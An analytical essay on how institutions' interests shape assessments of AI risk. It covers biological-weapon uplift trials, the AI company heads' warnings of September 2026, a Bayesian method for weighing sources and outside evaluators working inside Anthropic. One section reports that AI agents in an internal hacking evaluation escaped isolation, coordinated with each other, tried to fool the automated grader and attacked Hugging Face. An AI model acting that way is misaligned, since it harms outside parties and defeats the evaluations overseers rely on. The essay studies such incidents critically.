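| SecureBio, 2025 | AI models and virologists | Written test | o3 beat 94% of virologists |
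| Anthropic, 2025 | Volunteers with and without AI | Planning | 2.53 times (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Slight trend towards AI; too small to tell |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | 57 novices | Work on a computer | 4.16 times |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; 1.4 times on a typical task, uncertain |
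| Beam's developer, 2026 | 20 people | Planning | No significant difference from Kimi K3 |

The results correlate much more closely with the method and the age of the model than with the interests of the people who ran the trials. In 2024, two companies and a research institute all found no significant uplift from the models then available. A year later, Anthropic reported a large uplift, with much the same commercial interests but a stronger model. Written and computer-based tasks produced the largest effects, whoever set them, and laboratory work produced the smallest.

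An organization's interests are easier to see in how it designs, describes and interprets its tests than in the measurements themselves. Beam's developer picked a comparison that was unlikely to make its model look bad, then claimed more than the trial could support. SecureBio built its reputation on the kind of test that makes AI look most dangerous, and it expects the next laboratory trial to be more alarming than the last. Anthropic decides what its own thresholds mean. These choices don't make the numbers false, but each affects what people who read only the headline will believe.

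The table cannot show whether the results for experts reflect institutional interests or methods. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic was the only organization still running expert uplift trials by July 2026. Its rising concern could reflect better models, its own priorities or both, and there is no second set of results for comparison. This gap is serious because trained biologists are more likely than novices to succeed with a biological weapon.

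The evidence on novices is better but dated. The best single estimate for mid-2025 models is a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical laboratory task, with a plausible range from no improvement to 2.6-fold. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, about 7% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. A success rate well above that, with the internet group still near 5%, would be strong evidence that the weak 2025 result came from the models' mistakes rather than a lasting limit on what a chatbot can teach.

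## The AI companies' warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the most advanced American models were dangerous and that someone independent should test them before release. Taken alone, these statements went against the companies' interests, since a company that sells AI models would normally prefer people to think them safe. But both companies were expected to go public, and critics had several theories about how the warnings might benefit them.

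### From the Hugging Face break-in to the share listings

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated grader. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, because they were worried about a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

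Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators admitted in a footnote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Any bias is therefore more likely to be in the report's wording than in its count of agents, and would probably make the incident sound milder.

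Later in July the companies argued publicly about regulation, in statements that Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists by date. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter backing open-weight models. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese developers. The next day Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that widely available AI protects against control by a few companies and governments. Most of these positions suited the speaker's business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. OpenAI is the exception, because it signed Huang's letter even though it also earns its money mainly from closed models.

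Also on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share could reflect the people it attracts, what they learn there or the example of its founders, who also signed.

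On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He said the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

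Four days later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was warning about what such a group might be capable of, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

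Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators as if they were employees, that companies in democratic countries agree limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on 14 September, in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. By late September reporters were asking a similar question. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press suggested that the answer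 might lie in the November elections and the expected share listings. Anthropic has since listed at $83 a share.

### Danger as advertising

The simplest criticism is that the warnings also advertise the companies' products, since a customer may assume that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity can handle office work. Quartz, a business news site, had already described an essay that Amodei published in January as a "positioning statement". In the essay, he used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times to describe the danger, and the phrase would describe the product equally well.

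If the warnings were advertising, we would expect the companies to stress dangers that make their models sound capable, play down doubts about their own competence, and issue the strongest warnings when they have something to sell. The timing fits, since Karpf, who accepts that Amodei may be sincere, notes that Anthropic was preparing its listing and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The dangers the companies chose also fit, because only a very capable model could take over the internet.

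The rest of the evidence fits a commercial motive less well. Hubinger told the public that Anthropic had no plan shortly before the company hoped to sell shares, which was unlikely to reassure investors. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened at Anthropic, when he could have presented the attack as a rival's mistake. Huang and Zuckerberg also had AI products to promote and chose a much more optimistic message, so it is not clear that fear sells best.

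Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei announced new limits on the company's own development. They had fallen below $83 the week before. Investors may have liked the caution, expected the limits to slow Anthropic's rivals too, or been reacting to something else that morning. Even if the announcement caused the rise, that would show only that the warning was profitable, not that it was untrue.

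### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now at a research centre in Berkeley, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which she said people already use to kill. The article also lists the environmental effects of data centres, hacking by AI agents and mass surveillance as subjects companies might prefer to avoid.

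Unlike the advertising theory, this theory predicts that companies trying to distract the public will say little about harms their customers and products cause now, even when admitting to those harms would make the products sound impressive. The companies' safety frameworks are good evidence for this, since none has a category for surveillance or military use. Similarly, Amodei listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption at the start of his September essay, but not surveillance or war.

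But Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon over those two uses, and a company that wanted the public to forget about military AI would be unlikely to start the year's most prominent dispute about it. The charge fits Anthropic's competitors better. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

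Hacking is also an awkward item on the list, because the Hugging Face attack was a present harm and the companies' warnings drew attention to it. Shoker's complaint is strongest as a point about proportion. A newspaper has limited room for articles about AI, and one predicting a future swarm of agents may displace one about a drone strike, whether or not anybody planned it.

### Rules that would burden smaller rivals

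According to the theory Alexander calls the most popular, large AI companies gain from fear of AI because the government may trust only a few large, well-connected companies to build something very dangerous. This is Stigler's classic form of regulatory capture. The *Washington Examiner* made this accusation in a July headline, *Anthropic Armageddon: Dario Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition*.

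Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the related argument that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. That could be true even if everyone who gave a warning was sincere.

The theory predicts that the companies will ask for rules that cost their competitors more than themselves. Anthropic's requests give a mixed result:

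| Request | What Anthropic has done itself | Whom it would hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Committed to it without waiting for others | Frontier companies that prefer secrecy |
| A wait before a new model can help to build the next | 14 days, against the 60 to 90 days it wants in law | Companies trying to overtake the leader |
| Slower development | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | The leader, if it acts alone |
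| Chip export controls and a crackdown on copying American models | Nothing to give up | Chinese developers, and firms that use their cheap models |

The waiting period shows why sincerity and self-interest are hard to separate. Suppose that each wait of *w* days delays a company's next model by *w* days. If every company waits, the leader keeps its lead. If only the leader waits, it loses *nw* days over *n* models. Over three models, a 14-day wait would lose it 42 days. A 90-day wait would lose it 270, more than the eight months by which CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to trail American models. A sincere leader and one who mainly wanted to stay ahead would therefore both want the law to bind everyone, and both would accept only a short wait until then. Amodei is open about this, writing that coordination would let companies do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United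 States' lead in AI".

The effect on small companies is easier to investigate. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that some bills try to protect smaller AI developers by applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such a rule does not directly burden a startup that competes with Anthropic. Startups say the exemption does not really spare them compliance costs. They have an interest in saying so, but they could show it by publishing what they spend on compliance, and lawmakers could ask them to.

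Of the requests, the one about copying most clearly favours Anthropic, because Anthropic sells the kind of expensive model that other developers copy. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter supporting open weights, though it says it has never sought a ban on them. Some of the reasons for a crackdown are good, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gave anyone who downloaded it dangerous hacking abilities. But those reasons would be more convincing from somebody who did not compete with Z.ai.

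### Sacks and the opponents of regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down. The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex" and suggests that many organisations, not just one or two companies, make money from fear. His complaint is closer to the one that a few philanthropists fund most research on catastrophic risk than to the one about share prices. Trump's version, as the Associated Press summarises it, is that the warnings are a hoax designed to help China.

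These theories conflict. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on Chinese access to chips, which would be odd if it were spreading a hoax for China's benefit. A network of nonprofits would have no reason to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. Someone who believes all of these theories is probably influenced more by dislike of the warnings than by study of the motives behind them.

The critics have interests as well. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI to go unregulated have been promoting the claim that safety concerns are a paid campaign. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI risk. The administration had made deals with technology companies that tied the economy more closely to their success, so it had reason to welcome the idea that the danger was imaginary. These interests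 do not make the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's share listing does not make Amodei wrong.

### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander argued that all the corporate theories were clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's best evidence for the claim about outsiders is the survey of 1,580 AI researchers, though he has no matching survey of company staff. He also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Yoshua Bengio warns of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton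 worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger, so he belongs with the people who left companies rather than with the outsiders.

Even so, this evidence refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger. It is much weaker evidence against the other theories, because a company can exploit a fear that independent scientists share, and the distraction theory requires only that the companies talk about one real danger more than another.

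The claim about early beliefs is well documented for Amodei. In October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, he took part in a long discussion of AI catastrophe with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He therefore could not have invented these views to sell shares in 2026.

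But someone whose worries were sincere from the start can still choose which to mention, when to mention them and what remedy to propose. If Amodei has been worried since 2013, his worry cannot explain why he called for a slowdown in September 2026 and not a year earlier. He says faster progress and the Hugging Face attack prompted the call. Anthropic was also approaching its listing, so we can't tell from the date alone which mattered.

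His earlier statements help a little. He had called for mandatory testing in July, and in June, before the agents attacked anything, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI. So the request for rules came first, and only the call to slow down was new in September. That was a change of mind, since he also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. We learn more from someone who changes his recommendation after new evidence than from someone who issues the same warning every year.

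Alexander's material also shows that a company can have both sincere leaders and commercial ones. He quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as an adviser at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley recalled that he proposed a coalition to avoid an arms race and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei's beliefs in 2013 are therefore weak evidence about why OpenAI warned the public in 2026.

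### What the warnings cost

The argument that the plots would be foolish is the weakest of Alexander's three, because companies sometimes adopt foolish plans. It also depends on how much the warnings hurt the companies, and on whether they could have expected to gain more than they lost.

The companies did act against some of their own political and commercial interests. The president attacked the warnings, and both companies need the federal government's goodwill. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead to follow its mission. That is his own account, but outsiders can check a six-week delay more easily than a claim about principles.

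Some of the downsides of issuing the warnings soon shrank. The White House later backed an accord that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that voters in the midterm elections showed they were unhappy about AI. A company that had asked for regulation in September would be in a good position to help write it. Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in September, but it wouldn't have been foolish to expect it.

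The costs therefore make it unlikely that the warnings are purely cynical, but they don't show that the warnings are disinterested. A six-week delay would be an expensive way to advertise, but it is a small sacrifice compared with stopping, which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable.

### People who left

People who leave AI companies offer a more direct test of whether concern about AI is only a way of raising a company's value, because they keep their knowledge but lose the company's reasons for speaking. Several stayed concerned after giving up or risking their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic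 Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before he would have owned them. Coxon told Mills that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

These cases are strong evidence of sincerity, since few people would give up that much to repeat an advertisement. They are much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the people who resign in protest are the ones who worry most. If only 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees thought the company was gambling with human lives, those 56 people could supply one resignation a month for more than four years, even if the other 99% disagreed with them.

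The number of employees who leave could also understate how many are worried. Alexander has argued that worried employees should stay and help the more careful companies keep their lead, and each one who takes his advice is one fewer resignation for outsiders to count. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees with Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks that this plan amounts in practice to the same race that worries everybody. Other employees may leave and say nothing. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier protest by current and former staff, who said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

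To tell how much their employers influenced Coxon and Kokotajlo, we would need to know what they believed before joining. Leaving also gives people new incentives. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his reputation now depends partly on the danger being real. Such incentives are less of a concern with Hinton, who was already famous and near the end of his career when he left Google.

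Former employees also disagree with one another. Shoker left OpenAI and thinks the companies talk too much about extinction. LeCun left Meta to start his own company and remained unworried. If employers had been controlling what their staff thought, we might expect their views to shift in a similar direction after they left.

Coxon, who had left Anthropic, agreed with Hubinger and Amodei that the danger was serious, so working for the company did not make people there deny it. Coxon wanted a pause. Amodei still ran Anthropic, which would lose its income if development stopped, and he wanted a slower race under rules that would preserve the company's lead. He has other reasons for rejecting a pause, including the fear that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. But if Anthropic's interests influenced him, they probably influenced his choice of remedy. Readers can accept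 much of his account of the danger and still look to others for advice on how to respond.

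## What the cases share and how to weigh an estimate by its source

Amodei's call for a slowdown is the last of nine cases in which institutions with something at stake assessed a danger. We can show an error only in the first two, because satellites and searchers later established what the Soviet Union and Iraq possessed. Nobody yet knows how large the danger is in the other seven, so for those the table gives which way the assessors leaned.

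| Case | Who assessed it | What they stood to gain or avoid | Error or emphasis | What corrected it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers and missiles, 1954–76 | Armed services, CIA, Team B | Bigger budgets; a harder line towards Moscow | Too high in 1960, the Air Force most of all; too low later in the decade | Satellite photographs; later counts of bombers |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | CIA and most other agencies; the White House | Not missing a hidden programme again; support for a war | Too high, and more certain in public than in secret | Inspectors in Iraq; the specialists' dissent, if the public had seen it |
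| Lists of AI risks | Companies, nonprofits, standards bodies, academics | Reputation, funding, quick publications | Assessors list the dangers they already work on | Open-ended searches; records of incidents |
| Expert surveys, 2026 | Security officials; AI risk researchers | Attention to their own field | Probably high, because of self-selection and broad definitions | The same question put to differently recruited panels |
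| Companies' safety frameworks | Five AI companies | Sales, contracts, freedom to release models | Weapons and hacking included; dependence, surveillance and military use left out | Outsiders or legislators choosing the dangers |
| Government AI institutes | CAISI, UK AISI | Approval of their governments | CAISI publicised Chinese models' faults; its scores mostly hold up | The same reports on American models |
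| Defence and the race with China | Pentagon, Congress, think tanks | Avoiding blame for defeat; winning a contract dispute | Rivals and an awkward supplier stressed; failures of their own systems played down | Published failure rates; courts |
| AI and biological weapons | AI companies, nonprofits, a government laboratory | Sales for companies, grants for nonprofits | No consistent direction in the measurements | Larger trials that others can repeat |
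| Warnings of September 2026 | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Share listings; rules that bind rivals | Danger stressed; remedies that preserve the leader's position | Evaluators who can see the companies' evidence |

These cases are not a random sample, so the table can't show how often institutions distort their assessments. Historians remember the missile gap because the estimate was wrong, and the AI cases attracted attention because institutions disagreed or critics accused someone of bias.

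### Choosing dangers and measuring them

In the AI cases, interests affected which dangers institutions studied much more clearly than what they found. CAISI counted Communist Party narratives because the White House had told it to look for foreign influence, but it also reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American equivalent, which did not suit the Commerce Department. No leading AI company tracks surveillance or emotional dependence in its framework, but the companies' first trials on biological weapons gave much the same result as RAND's.

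The Soviet estimates break this pattern. In August 1960 every service was assessing the same danger, and their forecasts ranked in the order one would expect from their budgets. They had almost no evidence that could contradict them. Their highest and lowest forecasts for mid-1963 were 500 launchers apart. Thirteen months later, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the gap was at most 175. Interests have less influence on public benchmark results, because another laboratory can rerun the benchmark. They should therefore most affect the AI estimates that nobody can check, such as the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 or the abilities of a rival's unreleased model. The 2026 surveys cannot be used to test this because neither team published its results by employer.

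An institution's interests were also a poor guide to the direction of any single finding. In each of the seven AI cases, at least one institution published something its interests would not predict. Google's researchers listed present harms, a bank paid for a survey with higher estimates of catastrophe than the campaigners' survey, and three AI companies agreed to track AI that automates research, a capability all three want. In 1960 the Army and Navy overestimated the Soviet force, although a low estimate suited them.

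Slant was often easier to see in a summary than in the results. The public paper on Iraq dropped the specialists' dissent, IST's executive summary left out its panel's low estimates of extinction risk, and Lutnick drew conclusions about all foreign AI from tests of one company's models. A reader with little time will usually learn more from the results section than from the press release.

Few cases in the table involve organisations assessing their own products, and these organisations may be less prone to exaggerate risks than to miss them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds that organisations often systematically underestimate the risks of their own systems. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX airliner had already worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots, and two fatal crashes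 followed. Kroll and colleagues blame commercial pressure, but also ordinary failures to imagine how parts might interact or to combine what different teams knew. They drew these lessons from disasters, so their sample leaves out organisations that judged their risks correctly. They also reject the idea of existential risk from AI, and one of the four works at Google. Their evidence is a reason to expect AI companies to overlook some risks, but it is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

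### The effect of sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest affects findings, but there is no comparable measurement for AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

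Cochrane reported its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 1.27 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
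| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry studies did. If both groups tested equally good products, independent sponsors would have found about a fifth fewer favourable results than industry did in the same number of studies (1 − 1/1.27, or 21%). But companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

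The reviewers thought that bias was the better explanation, and that the standard checklists for judging a trial's quality could not detect it. Industry studies did no worse on most of those checks and did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives the real treatment. The reviewers suggested other routes for bias, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data, selects what to report and describes the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). The developer of Beam used one of these routes when it compared its model with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet alone.

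A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials that only industry paid for (92%), and in 85 of 106 trials that had other funders as well (80%). The favourable share was 1.15 times as high in the industry-only trials, but the study reports an odds ratio of 2.9, because the odds of a favourable result were about 12 to 1 in those trials and 4 to 1 in the others. A journalist could accurately call the effect small or large, depending on which measure they used.

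The medical evidence applies best to an AI company that tests its own model and finds it safe. It suggests that readers should discount such a result moderately but not discard it. However, the figure for harms, which is the closest match to a safety test, is also the least certain. Cochrane based it on four papers and rated the evidence as very low quality. The interval runs from favorable findings about harm being a third less common in sponsored studies than in others to almost three times as common, so we can't tell whether sponsors affect these findings.

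The comparison is also less useful when the sponsor's interest is unclear. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, but an AI company might gain from either a reassuring or an alarming result. Medicine also has thousands of similar trials that declare their funding, whereas there are about ten uplift trials for biological weapons, and their methods differ too much for anyone to calculate a comparable ratio.

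### A worked example

Readers can adjust for a source's interests with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For example, if 100 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real and severe, a reader who hasn't yet heard any warning should give each one a 10% chance of being among those 100.

Suppose a neutral body assesses 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. It raises the alarm about a real danger with probability 0.9 and about a harmless one with probability 0.3. On average, it will raise 90 true alarms and 270 false ones. If it warns about a particular danger, the chance that the danger is real is 90 out of 360, or 25%.

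If 100 of 1,000 suspected threats are real, an institution that gains from raising the alarm might warn about 95% of the real threats and 80% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 true alarms and 720 false ones, so its warning raises the probability that a threat is real only from 10% to 12% (95 out of 815). An institution that loses by raising the alarm might warn about half of the real threats and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 50 true alarms and 45 false ones, so its warning raises the probability to 53% (50 out of 95).

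If the prior probability that a danger is real is *p*, and the assessment body warns with probability *a* when it is real and *b* when it is not, the probability that it is real after a warning is *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given prior, the result depends only on the ratio *a*/*b*. The same method gives the probability after the body investigates and does not warn.

| Source | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | After a warning | After silence |
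|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12% | 2.7% |
| Loses by alarm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% | 5.5% |

A warning from the reluctant body is the most informative because that body rarely gives false warnings. But it misses half of the real dangers, so its silence is less reassuring than a neutral body's.

A second neutral warning helps only if it adds evidence. If two neutral bodies work independently, both will warn about 81 of the 100 real dangers and 81 of the 900 harmless ones, so the probability rises to 50%. If the second body relies on the same data and always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 25%. If it copies the first body half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability is about 33%. The agencies that counted Soviet missiles in 1960 shared nearly all their evidence, so their estimates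 were closer to copies than to independent judgments.

### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a finding that harms the body that publishes it, like the reluctant body's warning in the example. Anthropic made one when it disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters. The Hyland panel, which included defence contractors, made another when it concluded that the Soviet missile programme was not a crash effort.

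It is often hard to tell whether a statement harms the speaker. Amodei's warnings might have frightened customers or impressed them. Suppose that before hearing a warning, a reader thinks Anthropic is equally likely to gain or lose from alarm. With the figures in the table, the reader's estimate after the warning should be 16%, rather than the 32% given by averaging 12% and 53%. A body that gains from alarm warns far more often than one that loses, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic gains. To get much above 16%, the reader needs separate evidence that the warning hurt Anthropic, such as a delayed product or a lost contract.

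The source must also risk losing something by making the particular claim being weighed. Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon put a contract at risk, which makes its doubts about Claude in combat more believable, but not its opinion of Chinese models.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The rates in the example are invented. To estimate them for a real institution, we would need a record of its past warnings and of which ones proved true. Historians can partly reconstruct such a record for the Air Force in the 1950s, but the AI institutions are only a few years old, and most of their warnings concern events that have not happened.

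Small changes to a rate can matter a great deal. If the reluctant body warned about 15% of supposed dangers that were harmless, instead of 5%, the probability after its warning would fall from 53% to 27%. The false-alarm rate is also the easiest number to abuse, because a reader who dislikes an institution can assume a high one. It is fairer to choose the rates before hearing the institution's view.

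People who trust a source equally can also disagree about the danger. The median estimate was 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and about 50% in the Harvard audience. If both groups heard a new warning from a neutral body with the rates above, the researchers' median would rise to about 14% and the audience's to 75%.

Real assessments also contain more than a yes or a no, and a reader who can check the data and methods should use them directly. The calculation is most useful when the evidence is secret or very technical and the reader has little to judge by except who is speaking.

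### Recorded dissent and rival teams

Institutions can also change how they produce assessments so that readers need to discount them less. The easiest change is to publish disagreements. In the intelligence cases, formal dissents were usually more accurate than the majority view. The Army was closer to the truth in 1960, and so were the Energy Department on aluminium tubes, the State Department on Iraq's nuclear programme and the Air Force on drones. The Air Force's dissent on missiles in September 1961 was wrong. None of these dissents changed the main estimate at the time, and in 2002 the public did not learn who disagreed. Recording dissent therefore does more to inform readers than to correct the institution, and it informs them only if the published version includes it.

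Rival teams have a worse record in these cases, although the idea behind them is sound. Mitchell judges Team B by the rules that the debate scholars Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede set out for a fair contest. Each side presents its own case and then faces the strongest objections to it, and an outside party decides only after both sides have finished. Team B's members leaked their conclusions early, which in Mitchell's view made them judges of their own case. Unlike a student debate, an intelligence exercise usually has no judge who can penalise cheating. A rival team on AI risk would need members whom neither side had chosen alone, and a question that allowed the team to conclude that the danger was smaller than the official estimate.

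In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This avoids the main weakness of Team B, because neither side can redefine the question afterwards. None of the nine cases includes a full adversarial collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer in 2025, when each tested the other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reason for sharing findings: "no single research team can explore the full space" of possible tests. Cross-testing can reveal faults that a developer would not look for in its own model, but it is a poor check on interests that both companies share. For example, neither would have a commercial reason to test for emotional dependence.

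### METR inside Anthropic

In the historical cases, better access to evidence corrected estimates more reliably than argument did. Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, and inspectors concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges, though the United States invaded before they had finished their work. The equivalent for AI is to give outsiders access to the companies' evidence.

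Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model are not enough. A model can do damage inside a company before release, much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it, and the model may recognise a test. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it would benefit from more access, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for its point because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

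METR had already shown that a review of a company's own report can find errors. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

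The terms then improved. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

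Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the first large report to test how much a reader gains from this. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

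*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public version left out this uncertainty, as the public paper on Iraq's weapons did in 2002, and that omission matters more than the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2.

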